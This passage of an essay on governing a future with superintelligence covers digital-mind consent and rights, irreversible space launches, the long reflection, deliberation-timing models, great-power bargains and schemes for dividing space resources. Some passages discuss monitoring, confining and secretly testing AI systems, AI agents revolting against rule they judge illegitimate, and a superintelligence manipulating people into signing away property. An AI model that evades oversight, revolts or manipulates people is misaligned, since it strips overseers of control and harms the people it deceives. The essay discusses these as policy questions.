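Bostrom and Shulman accept that programmers may choose an AI's motives, but they hold that an AI able to give informed consent should not work without it. They don't consider consent a reliable safeguard when somebody has engineered it, or when demand from employers produces enormous numbers of copies of an unusually compliant mind. They would therefore add a test that does not depend on what the mind says: nobody should create a mind whose life will probably be wretched, even if its makers designed it to be glad that it exists. Founders who adopted this test would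 have to decide what makes a digital mind's life go badly, which is a question of value.

Defenders of designed consent can reply that nobody chooses their first desires and that parents also shape what their children want. But parents have much less control, children often rebel, and few parents sell their children's obedience. A designed mind's consent would be better evidence if someone who did not profit from its work had set its preferences, and if similar minds sometimes refused.

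Safety makes this harder to arrange. Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company secretly tests her in virtual situations to make sure she is safe. The usual safety methods also include confining such a system, monitoring it and modifying its goals. These practices are normal with software but would deeply wrong a person. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay creating such minds until they can resolve these problems, though they do not claim that ethical alignment is impossible. Founders face a related difficulty, because admitting a mind whose goals nobody has adjusted may be dangerous, but if the developer has set its goals, it may vote as the developer would like.

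### Governing a population without rights

If a country with 50 million people contained a billion digital minds, humans would be less than 5 per cent of its inhabitants. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* claims that a government is illegitimate if it upholds the rights of only a small percentage of the population it governs. A state could quickly get into this position by letting one developer mass-produce minds on its territory.

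The argument assumes that digital minds have rights, which is the point in dispute. Even if they do, upholding someone's rights does not always mean giving them a vote. Governments protect children without letting them vote, and few people think this makes the governments illegitimate. However, children grow up and vote, and every adult voter was once a child. A majority of digital minds that could never vote would always depend on people who had never been in their position.

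Legitimacy also gives a state a reason to control the creation of digital minds, since otherwise any company with enough hardware could make a legitimate government illegitimate by creating them. The essay adds that a state can protect only so many minds, and that they will be cheap to copy but may be expensive to protect. It suggests that governance might focus first on preventing their creation. Prevention would avoid both kinds of error for as long as it worked, but developers may create digital minds without noticing. Caviola and Saad's participants disagreed about whether people will create them deliberately or as a by-product of other AI development.

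A framework that did not mention digital minds would leave them under the control of whoever made or used them. The essay argues that this is the real alternative to governing them, and that it is harder to justify than a government that considers their interests. It also warns that capable AI agents with broadly human values might endanger humans by revolting against rule they considered illegitimate, as people have done. Founders who exclude digital minds to keep humans in control would have to weigh that danger against the risk that digital minds would outvote humans if included.

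## Irreversible moves made while deliberation continues

While a society debates membership and shares, people may take irreversible steps. A company might launch self-replicating probes, which build copies of themselves from material they find, so one launch could eventually settle a galaxy. Others might seize asteroids, redesign their own minds or create millions of new ones.

Suppose a company sends a probe to the nearest star, a little over four light years away, at a tenth of the speed of light. Ten years later, everyone else decides the company should not have sent it. The probe is already a light year away, and a pursuer flying 10 per cent faster would need a hundred years to catch it. By then the probe would have arrived and begun to copy itself. After 37 doublings there would be more than a hundred billion probes, about one for every star in the Milky Way.

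Without a rule, whoever moves fastest can settle the matter for everyone, as with unclaimed asteroids. If founders forbid such launches, someone must be able to stop every one, anywhere in the world, because a single failure could defeat the ban.

### The case for waiting

Waiting wastes energy, because stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses it. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the possible loss by assuming that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars and that each could support 10^10 people. Each second of delay in settling it would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

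Bostrom concluded from this that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what they could support, while a catastrophe that ended civilisation would lose all of it. For someone who wants to maximise total well-being, reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

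The expansion of the universe also carries galaxies out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the loss at "about one part in five billion" of the reachable total each year. That is roughly three galaxies a year, but Ord argued that the relative loss is what matters.

| Delay | Share of reachable resources lost |
|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
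| 100 million years | 2% |

*Forecast for the Next Eon*, an essay on cosmology and the future of intelligence, warned that settling space too cautiously could forfeit a substantial fraction of all the experiences humanity might have had. By Ord's figure, a loss that large would take hundreds of millions of years of caution.

Ord therefore proposed that humanity proceed in three stages. It would first reach "existential security", where the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It would then undertake the long reflection, and carry out the plans it had settled on only afterwards. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill described the long reflection, which he later treated as one version of his viatopia. He imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, which is very little time compared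 with the billions of years that might follow. His main reason was the history of moral error. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, and people today probably make similar mistakes.

The calculation is different for someone who cares mainly about people alive now. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only these people, leaving out the future generations that dominated Bostrom's argument of 2003. It assumes that people alive now have on average 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 is roughly 40. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case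 for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they consider delays to different technologies. A ban on superintelligence might prolong the current death rate of about 170,000 people a day. A ban on interstellar launches would not cause any deaths if it left medicine alone. Founders who treat "irreversible technology" as one category could therefore impose a very harmful delay on superintelligence in order to get a far less harmful one on interstellar launches.

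### What a long wait would require

Ord compared the first two stages to designing a constitution for humanity. He described something close to a minimal framework when he guessed that the world could best reach existential security with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Robin Hanson quotes this passage in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021).

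Hanson doubts that anything so minimal could sustain the second stage. Many small choices add up, and within a few decades they can change a society so deeply that reversing them is no longer practical. A government that wanted to prevent this for centuries would have to control far more of people's lives than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson also fears that the pause would never end. People would grow used to a static world and come to think it proper. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could block it forever.

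Founders could meet the first point by banning only a few things, and Hanson accepts that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time might be possible. A ban on interstellar launches would leave people free to change their cities, families and religions. But it would give up part of what made the long reflection attractive, because the people who finally decided about the stars would be the products of centuries of unplanned cultural change, and perhaps of deliberate changes to their minds.

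Founders could address the second point by making the ban expire unless people renew it. A small group could then no longer prolong the pause, but it could end the pause if renewal also needed a strong consensus. Either way, the rule for ending deliberation favours one side before the debate starts.

*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion, attributes the dispute to differing values, since Hanson does not especially want present human values to steer the future. That difference may explain why the goal does not appeal to him, but his points about enforcement and vetoes do not depend on it.

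EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, reports a further criticism that matters more for founders. Almost eliminating the risk of catastrophe would probably require large, irreversible decisions about world government, space and the enhancement of human minds, the same decisions people were supposed to discuss during the reflection. If so, the stages of reducing risk and reflecting overlap, because a world able to enforce a thousand-year wait would already have chosen much of its government.

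The philosopher Lukas Gloor questions how much it would help to secure humanity's survival first and leave the hard moral questions to wiser successors. A common argument for this approach is that those successors could decide not to settle space if they found that it would cause great suffering. Gloor replies that this helps mainly in worlds where careful, well-meaning people are in charge, which are the worlds least likely to go badly. Most of the suffering he worries about comes from futures in which events pass a point of no return and such people never get control. His argument supports stopping specific dangerous moves early rather than relying on later reflection to correct them.

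Other critics think that a long pause would make people worse at reasoning. Groups that misunderstand the world do worse in war and commerce. Without that pressure, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or because believers shame anyone who disagrees. If the economy also stopped growing, people could gain only at one another's expense, and they would use moral arguments to fight over resources. Japan closed itself to most of the world for over two centuries without making any great advance as a result. These critics would rather people reflect while society keeps growing and expanding.

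This is a good argument against stopping growth, but growth can continue during the wait. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, and humanity uses roughly 12 trillion. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would take about a thousand years to reach the Sun's whole output, so a ban on leaving the Solar System would not limit growth for a long time. If AI made energy use double every year, it would take only 45 years. Allowing expansion within the Solar System also carries a risk. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill warns that a country or company that seized the Solar System's unclaimed resources could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent superiority without fighting anyone.

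### How long to deliberate

*The nutshell kings* (2022), a polemic in favour of settling space, asks supporters of delay how long a delay would be enough. A simple model can give a rough answer.

Suppose a society faces one irreversible choice, which will turn out either well or badly. Its chance of choosing well is 50 per cent today and would approach 90 per cent with unlimited deliberation. Each century of deliberation halves the gap to 90 per cent, so the chance is 70 per cent after one century and 80 per cent after two. Each year of waiting also reduces the value at stake by a fixed fraction, because resources are lost or because some disaster might end the deliberation.

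The society should keep deliberating until the yearly percentage gain in its chance of choosing well falls to the yearly cost of waiting. If b is the chance today, a the best achievable chance, c the yearly cost and k the rate of learning (0.69 divided by the number of years it takes to halve the gap), the best waiting time is

t = (1/k) × ln[(a − b)(k + c) / (a × c)]

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number.

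| Yearly cost of waiting | Best wait | Chance of choosing well by then |
|---|---|---|
| One part in five billion (lost galaxies only) | about 2,400 years | 90% |
| 0.01% | about 500 years | 89% |
| 0.1% | about 180 years | 79% |
| 1% | none | 50% |

Even if losing galaxies is the only downside of waiting, the optimal wait in the model is 2,400 years rather than a million, because by then there is almost nothing left to learn. The lost galaxies hardly matter once waiting has any other downside. For example, a one-in-a-thousand yearly risk of disaster shortens the optimal wait to less than two centuries.

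Slower learning lengthens the best wait only up to a point. If waiting causes a loss of 0.1 per cent a year, a society that halves the gap every 10 years should wait about 50 years, and one that needs 200 years to halve it should wait about 200. A society that needs 600 years should not wait at all, because it learns too slowly to make up for the loss. Bostrom found the same pattern in his models of AI safety, where very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, while researchers can study the actual system.

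The model makes strong assumptions. It treats outcomes as all or nothing, the yearly loss from waiting as constant, and the society as one agent that knows its own chances and agrees on what choosing well means. It also assumes that deliberation helps. If the critics of stagnation are right and people reason worse during a long pause, the best wait could be zero even when that yearly loss is zero.

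Rivals have the largest effect on how long a society should wait. Suppose waiting causes a 0.1 per cent loss each year, and there is also a 1 per cent chance each year that a rival acts first and takes the decision away. If the society thinks the rival is evil and would make a worthless choice, it should act at once, because waiting would lose more than it gains. If it thinks the rival is only as ignorant as itself and has a 50 per cent chance of choosing well, it should wait about 55 years instead of 180.

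If ten rivals each have an independent 1 per cent chance of moving in any year, the chance that none of them moves for 50 years is below 1 per cent. Each rival may also reason this way and act early because it fears the others. The first to move may be among the least careful, because, according to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

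In the example with the worthless rival, acting at once is worth 0.5, the chance of choosing well. If an enforceable ban stopped all rivals, the society could wait its 180 years, and the choice would be worth about 0.66 after allowing for what is lost by waiting. But whoever enforced the ban might become a tyranny. If that outcome is also worth nothing, and its probability is more than about 24 per cent, the ban is worse than acting at once. Hanson's worry about world government and Ord's case for patience both fit this calculation, and the main disagreement is over how likely the enforcer is to become a tyranny.

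### Agreements that people must make early or never

Waiting can also destroy options. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (March 2026), Fin Moorhouse argues that some good agreements are possible only while the parties don't know how things will turn out, just as nobody can insure a house against lightning after it has been struck. A rule that postponed every lasting commitment until people were wiser would prevent such agreements.

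Moorhouse's main example develops the bargain between the United States and China that he and MacAskill had proposed a year earlier. Suppose each country has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other, with the winner controlling 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each has logarithmic utility, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. The base-10 logarithm of 10,000 is 4 and that of 1 is 0, so the gamble has an average value of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each country should therefore prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 to the gamble, and an even split would give it 5,000.

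The two powers together need only 200 units to be as well off as they would be without a deal, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to divide. The surplus shrinks as the race becomes less even.

| Chance that the leader wins | Least the leader will accept | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 879 |

Both sides prefer an even split to a gamble only while each has between about an 8 and a 92 per cent chance of winning. Outside that range, the leader would rather gamble than accept half. A deal is still possible, but its terms must favour the leader more as the leader's chance of winning rises.

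Even a power that is behind should not expect to gain by waiting for its odds to improve. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, which gives the two sides a surplus of about 8,400 units to share. News next year will move that chance to either 70 or 90 per cent, with equal probability. The surplus will then be about 9,350 or 6,020 respectively, an average of about 7,700, so waiting destroys about 700 units on average.

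The result depends heavily on the powers' attitude to risk. A power that valued every unit equally would put the even gamble at 5,000.5 units and would have no reason to accept 5,000. A government that wanted to spread its ideology through as many star systems as possible could value units this way. The powers must also roughly agree on the odds. If two risk-averse powers each believed that they had a 95 per cent chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units. Overconfidence on both sides can therefore prevent a deal that would benefit both.

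Enforcement is the harder problem. Once one side is confident it could take everything, sanctions and a bad reputation no longer deter it. Moorhouse suggests several arrangements that might. The two powers could grow in step and retaliate against small violations, so that no single betrayal would be decisive, though this fails if one of them can build the decisive technology in secret. They could hand some decisions to AI systems that would punish a breach even by their own side, or jointly build an impartial force to uphold the terms. They could also merge functions, as the early members of the European Union did with trade policy. Moorhouse is unsure whether any of this would work but is "more hopeful than not". These arrangements would be new and largely untested when they were most needed.

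Individuals could make such agreements too. Suppose Annie and Bob will each own either 100 units or 10, depending on whether governments open space resources to private buyers. Bob dislikes risk and Annie does not mind it. Bob promises Annie 30 units if they both get 100, and Annie promises Bob 8 if they both get 10. Annie's average holding rises from 55 to 66. Bob's average falls, but he ends up with either 70 or 18. To someone with logarithmic utility, that is as good as a certain 35.5 units, compared with 31.6 without the agreement.

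People may sign away things they do not yet understand. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. If AI made human labour worthless, people who made such a mistake could never recover their losses by working.

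Moorhouse therefore proposes guardrails. A framework could cap how much of their future resources people may commit, perhaps at 10 per cent, or require them to show that they understand what they are giving up. An impartial body could cancel agreements that were clearly foolish when people made them, though it would have to distinguish misjudgement from regret over losing a fair bet. Agreements could also cover only who owns resources and leave open how the owners use them. Each guardrail would block some good agreements. A 10 per cent cap on states, for example, would prevent the even split between the two powers.

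If founders ban early agreements in general, the best candidates for an exception are agreements that spread power more widely, since they also leave later generations more options.

### Temporary rules and reversible steps

Founders could adopt temporary rules as a middle course between permitting everything and imposing a long reflection. MacAskill suggests that new global institutions and major laws should lapse after perhaps 20 years unless people reauthorise them. Thomas Jefferson argued similarly in a letter to James Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. If AI systems do most of the thinking, the rules could instead expire after a fixed amount of computation, since ten years might contain centuries' worth of debate. A ban could also start only when it is needed, for example when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. Governments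 may accept a delayed ban more easily, because it restricts nobody today.

As temporary rules near their end date, each side has a reason to build up its strength for the next negotiation, because the new terms will reflect who has become more powerful in the meantime. The agreement may also collapse before it expires. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years. Moorhouse thinks this may have made the treaty possible, because its members did not yet know what Antarctica's resources were worth. None of them could have used those 30 years to outgrow all the others.

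Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, shows what an interim agreement can achieve. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia created it in 1964, only two years after Congress had authorised an international system. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the rules kept its share above half however many countries joined, but it still needed some allied votes for important decisions. The other members accepted these terms in exchange for a promise of a new negotiation, which began in 1969. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent and began to transfer management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system.

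Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes keep a promise to give up power later. But the United States also shaped the system in the interim. The most important early choice was between medium-orbit satellites, which the telephone company AT&T favoured and which would mainly have served rich countries, and satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, which could serve poor countries through simpler ground stations. The United States wanted the second kind and got it. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, four years before the permanent agreements took effect. Forethought concludes that the United States traded long-term influence for speed and control over early decisions.

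The promise was also easy to make because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. A country that expected its lead in AI to grow would give up much more by agreeing to renegotiate, and by the time talks began, it might be impossible to hold that country to its word. Interim terms are therefore safest when they limit what the leader can do in the meantime, as a ban on launches would, rather than only promising other members a larger vote later.

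Founders could also allow an act on a small scale, so that people can learn from it before anyone does it on a large one. MacAskill suggests allowing travel beyond the Solar System only when inspectors have verified that its purpose is scientific. This approach works better for some acts than for others.

| Act | Reversible version | What remains if people change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Sending probes to other stars | A craft that carries instruments and cannot copy itself | Almost nothing |
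| Mining asteroids | A short lease on one site | The wealth and experience that the miner gained |
| Altering minds | A few volunteers, for a fixed time, with a way back | Volunteers who no longer want to go back |
| Creating digital minds | A small, fixed number | The minds themselves |

A pilot with probes would give up almost none of the options that a ban protects, but a pilot that alters or creates minds would give up more. Before a trial of altered minds begins, the organisers must decide whether a volunteer whose new outlook makes her refuse to return has the right to consent in her altered state. Switching off digital minds at the end of an experiment might mean killing them, so anyone who creates even ten should have a plan for supporting them indefinitely.

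## Proposals for dividing space resources after superintelligence

Even with a ban on interstellar launches, founders would still have to decide who may use the Sun's light, the Moon and the asteroids while the ban lasts. Existing space law answers part of this question, but it has few rules on the most valuable resources.

### What present law allows

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds all the major space powers, bars states from appropriating the Moon or any other part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Article I leaves every state free to explore and use space. Neither article specifies who owns extracted material.

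The law of the sea has two precedents for dividing space resources. No state owns the high seas, but a crew owns the fish it catches there. For the deep seabed, most states have agreed that the minerals are the common heritage of mankind and that miners need a licence from an international authority. The Moon Agreement of 1979 took the second approach, but fewer than twenty states joined it, and none of the leading space powers did.

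The United States took the first approach. A 2015 law lets American citizens own and sell the space resources they extract, while disclaiming American sovereignty over the places those resources come from. In 2020 the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles which state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. More than fifty countries have now accepted the Accords, but China and Russia have not. Critics reply that the Outer Space Treaty forbids appropriation "by means of use", which seems to cover mining.

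The distinction between a site and its contents makes sense for a small mine, but not if machines can take an entire asteroid apart. A company that took one apart would own every piece without ever having claimed the asteroid.

In November 2026 President Trump went beyond extraction rights and asserted an American right to develop and settle the solar system under American law (Dinner, 2026, *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*). A proclamation cannot release the United States from the Outer Space Treaty, but the treaty lets any party withdraw with a year's notice.

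### How first come, first served would work

If no law governs how space resources are divided, the first to arrive takes what it can use. Suppose two companies build self-expanding industries in space, each doubling in size every year until the available material runs out. If one starts a year before the other, it ends up with two thirds of the material, without having to attack the other or break a law. A two-year lead gives it 80 per cent, and a five-year lead 97 per cent.

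The United States may soon have such a lead. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson, 2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the country around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service, and whether the country could then "pull up the ladder" behind it. The first mover would get the scarce orbital slots and more chances to learn from failure, and could build with material already in space. Rivals could respond by jamming, hacking or striking launch sites, so the race might end in war.

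*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that whoever owns a Dyson swarm, a vast cloud of solar collectors around the Sun, controls the future, because no economy on Earth could compete with it. This assumes that the owner could defend the swarm while building it. If so, founders who postpone deciding how to divide space would in effect let the country with the best rockets take it.

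### Equal shares of sunlight

The most direct alternative is to give every living person an equal claim. If nine billion people divided the Sun's output, each would own about 4 × 10^16 watts, roughly 2,000 times the power humanity uses today. Since nobody could use that much at home, the claim would mainly be a right to collect rent. People who gathered less sunlight than their share would owe nothing. A company that gathered 1 per cent of all sunlight would have to rent the shares of 90 million people, and a public register could match the company with the cheapest shares on offer.

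This resembles Steiner's common fund for natural resources. It avoids one difficulty with his proposal, because nobody has to work out how much of the Sun's value comes from improvements people have made.

However, the rent would be close to zero for a long time. While companies used only 1 per cent of the sunlight, 99 per cent of the owners would have shares nobody wanted, and they would undercut one another. Owners would earn substantial income only once companies used most of the sunlight, perhaps long after wages had collapsed. Founders who wanted the scheme to support people sooner would have to set a minimum rent, which would slow the early industry that makes energy cheap.

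The scheme also needs rules about transactions and membership. Without them, companies might hire only people who lease their sunlight to the company at a discount, and somebody might run a million copies of a digital mind, collect a million shares and then shut the copies down. The scheme covers only the Sun, so other stars would remain open to whoever reached them first.

### Ownership through AI companies

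People could also come to own space by owning the companies that settle it. In 2025 Nick Bostrom proposed a model called Open Global Investment, in which companies develop AGI under government rules, and people and institutions worldwide can buy shares in those companies. He meant it as a way to govern AGI development, not to divide space. But if the same companies went on to do most of the mining and settling in space, their shareholders would get most of the proceeds.

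The model has the advantage of relying on company law and stock markets that already exist. It would also spread ownership more widely than a single national project would. A foreign government whose citizens own part of the leading company has less reason to sabotage it or start a rival project.

It would still spread ownership according to wealth. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorest half of adults own about 2 per cent of the world's wealth and the richest tenth about 76 per cent. As a rough illustration, if eight billion people divided the matter within reach, equivalent to about 20 billion galaxies like the Milky Way, in the same proportions, the poorest half would get an average of about a tenth of a galaxy each and the richest tenth about 19 galaxies each.

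| Group | Share of wealth | Galaxies per person |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest half | 2% | 0.1 |
| Next 40 per cent | 22% | 1.4 |
| Richest tenth | 76% | 19 |
| Everyone, if shares were equal | | 2.5 |

Actual shareholdings in AI companies are probably more concentrated than this, because poor people hold very little stock. Governments could change the result by buying shares for their citizens or taxing the companies. The final division under Open Global Investment therefore depends on tax law, which the model leaves to governments.

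### AI 2040's plan for space

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, is a scenario, meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction, in which the United States and China cooperate to delay superintelligence until 2040. Once superintelligence arrives, AI systems and governments work out together how to settle the stars. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the writing of *AI 2040*, explains that the team moved the material on space into an epilogue and a supplement on space governance because they worried that descriptions of which type of auction to use for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

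Much of what critics dispute is in those two documents. As *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* describes them, the epilogue distributes claims on space broadly and then lets people sell them. Wealthy people buy many of the claims with assets on Earth, so wealth from before AGI turns into permanent holdings in space. A tenth of the resources goes to people who behaved altruistically. The supplement discusses a waiting period before anyone may sell, which it describes as somewhat paternalistic, and releasing resources in stages: 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium, and so on.

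The epilogue accepts that this would create a permanent underclass, though one that is rich by 2026 standards. The main dispute is now over whether that is tolerable.

### Years of life and the race for position

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that inequality in space resources would matter even if everyone were rich, because those resources limit how long a digital mind can live. A mind that runs on a computer needs usable energy for every year it lives, so the owner of 1,000 galaxies could live roughly 1,000 times as long as the owner of one. Inequality in luxuries matters less as everyone gets richer, because a hundredth room adds little to a house. The essay describes the epilogue's arrangement as a sentence to die about 1,000 times sooner because of how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade when AGI arrived.

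Someone with a single galaxy could still live for an extremely long time. In January 2026, Alexander mocked fears of a permanent underclass in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2026), whose title sums up his reply that the worst-off person in such a future might own a moon. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much a person gains from the trillionth year of life compared with the first thousand years.

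The answer also affects how likely great powers are to make an early deal, since that depends on each extra unit of resources being worth less than the last. If more resources mean more years and every year counts equally, ambitious leaders have more reason to gamble.

The other complaint is that people who expect to keep whatever they hold when AGI arrives have a reason, before the division, to take reckless bets and to fight any safety measure that delays their gains. The supplement also warns that people who expect a division by bargaining power will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position.

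In Gordon Tullock's standard economic model of contests, competing for a prize can use up most of its value. Suppose a prize is worth 100, and each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. With two contestants, each does best to spend 25, so the contest uses up half the prize's value. With ten, each spends 9, and the contest uses up 90. An equal division that nobody can influence would avoid this spending. An award for altruism might not, because people would compete to look altruistic, and judges would find it hard to tell who really was.

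### Shares that nobody may sell

The essay's first remedy is to make the claims inalienable, so that people could not sell their share of space, pledge it as collateral or lease it for a thousand years. The law already treats human organs and rights to US Social Security benefits this way. Most owners could still use their share, for example by having it mined and the products sent home.

The obvious drawback is that this blocks trades that would benefit both sides. A woman with no interest in distant galaxies cannot trade her share of them for a house by the sea. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues more generally that the classic arguments for markets and democracy mostly hold in the far future, and that future conditions more often strengthen them than weaken them. The essay answers that selling the resources that determine how long one lives is similar to selling oneself into slavery, which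 is already forbidden. That comparison is strongest for the part of a share that keeps someone alive and much weaker for the second or third galaxy, so founders could protect a basic endowment and let people trade the rest.

They would also have to define a sale, since a ten-year lease of sunlight seems harmless but lasts a thousand years if it renews itself a hundred times. Some exchanges transfer no ownership. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives the example of Earl, who lives on Earth, and Andy, who lives in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl spends resources on what Andy values, and Andy runs copies of Earl in return. A ban that also covered indirect transfers might forbid this, even though both men approve of the result.

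### Leaving most of space for later

The second remedy is to divide only a small part now. The essay proposes allocating the first 1,000 light years and letting a future competition or civic process assign each further shell of 1,000 light years. If stars were spread evenly, the second shell would hold seven times as much as the first, and the tenth 271 times as much. Even a very unfair first round would affect only a tiny part of the total, and people could correct mistakes in one round before the next.

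The first winners would still have an advantage, since they would own the territory bordering the next shell and the industry needed to reach it. They could also use their resources to make themselves more intelligent and win again. The essay accepts that later rounds would need some adjustment for this but does not specify one.

Commenters on the essay also pointed out that if later rounds are open to everyone, people have a reason to create as many loyal copies or descendants as they can before the next one. The author replies that the rules could count a person's clones as one entity, and that forcing other offspring to share one's aims would violate their rights. As with votes, counting clones as one entity becomes less fair as they diverge, and protecting the rights of other offspring requires someone to judge how parents may influence their children.

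The supplement's timetable also risks losing galaxies to cosmic expansion. If each stage came ten times later than the last, the eighth would come after 100 million years, by which time about 2 per cent of the reachable galaxies would be lost. The tenth would come after ten billion years, when most of them would be out of reach. Founders could avoid this loss by sending probes to hold distant galaxies without using them, but they would then have to trust whoever controlled the probes.

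Alexander suggests another route to equality that blocks no trades. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he argues that voters might lose patience with immortal, unemployed plutocrats and tax them until their fortunes grow more slowly than the economy. If a family owns 1 per cent of everything, and its wealth grows by 3 per cent a year after tax while the economy grows by 5 per cent, it will own about 0.15 per cent after a century. Alexander considers this outcome fairly likely. Taxing the property requires a government that can reach it, which is plausible within the Solar System but much less so in another galaxy.

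| Proposal | Who has a claim | Whether claims can be traded | When the division happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | Whoever can get there | Extracted material can, sites cannot | As people arrive |
| Equal sunlight | Every living person | Owners can rent out their shares | Continuously, as the population changes |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders in AI companies | Yes | Whenever people invest |
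| *AI 2040* | People in general, with a tenth for altruists | Yes, perhaps after a waiting period | Possibly in stages over millennia |
| Inalienable shares | Everyone | No | Once |
| Later shells | Winners of future rounds | Left open | As settlement reaches each distance |

Most of these plans refer to people or to everyone, but none of the entries in the second column settles whether a digital mind could hold a claim. The answer could change the results more than any rule about trade.

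### The Russian vouchers

Those who want to restrict sales point to Russia's privatisation of state industry. Between October 1992 and June 1994, nearly 150 million citizens received vouchers with a face value of 10,000 roubles each. They could exchange them for shares, hand them to an investment fund or sell them at once. In *Privatizing Russia* (1995), Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, economists who had worked on the programme, calculated that at the price of vouchers, all of the industry on offer was worth less than $12 billion, about as much as one large American food company. Joseph Blasi, Maya Kroumova and Douglas Kruse found in *Kremlin Capitalism* (1997) that managers and workers together held roughly two thirds of the average privatised firm soon afterwards.

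Industry and incomes then became more concentrated. Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky (2005) estimated that by 2003, 22 business groups accounted for about 40 per cent of sales and employment in the industries they studied. Filip Novokmet, Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman (2018) found that the share of income going to the richest tenth of Russians rose from under 25 per cent in 1990–91 to over 45 per cent in 1996.

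Vouchers were only one cause of this. High inflation wiped out people's savings, and in 1995 and 1996 the government pledged large stakes in oil and metal companies to banks in return for loans. Daniel Treisman (2010) argues that even those deals explain only a small part of the rise in inequality, and that Soviet-era managers gained more than the new tycoons. The voucher programme shows that an equal handout need not lead to equal ownership, but not how equal ownership would have been if people had been unable to sell.

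The Russian case suggests that most people could sell their claims under *AI 2040*, though one commenter on the scenario doubted it because there would not be enough money on Earth to buy them all. When millions of people want cash and few buyers have any, the price falls. World wealth is about $500 trillion. If rich buyers spent a twentieth of it, they could offer $6,250 to each of the four billion poorest people, whose average wealth is about $2,500, and many would reasonably accept.

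Conditions in *AI 2040* are much better than they were in Russia, however. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, every citizen receives a yearly dividend that reaches $1.6 million in 2035, so hardly anyone would have to sell their claims to galaxies to pay for necessities. People might still sell because they were impatient or did not understand what they owned. A waiting period would help with both problems, but it would do little for people who were still poor when it ended. An income guarantee may therefore prevent more sales at low prices than a restriction on selling would, at least if people receive the income before the claims.

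### Whether ownership would survive at all

*On owning galaxies* considers this whole discussion misguided. It argues that property depends on somebody with the power to defend it. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish were stronger and took their gold. A superintelligence would have no more reason to respect entries in a government database than people have to respect the trees that dogs mark as their territory. Even if it nominally obeyed the law, it could easily persuade people to sign their property away. Several superintelligences might recognise one another's property, as countries recognise borders, but that arrangement would not include humans.

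The essay adds that a well-aligned AI might not preserve existing holdings either, because an AI that cared about humanity would have little reason to keep the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it was built. On this view, people who expect their shares to entitle them to moons are wrong whether or not the AI is well aligned.

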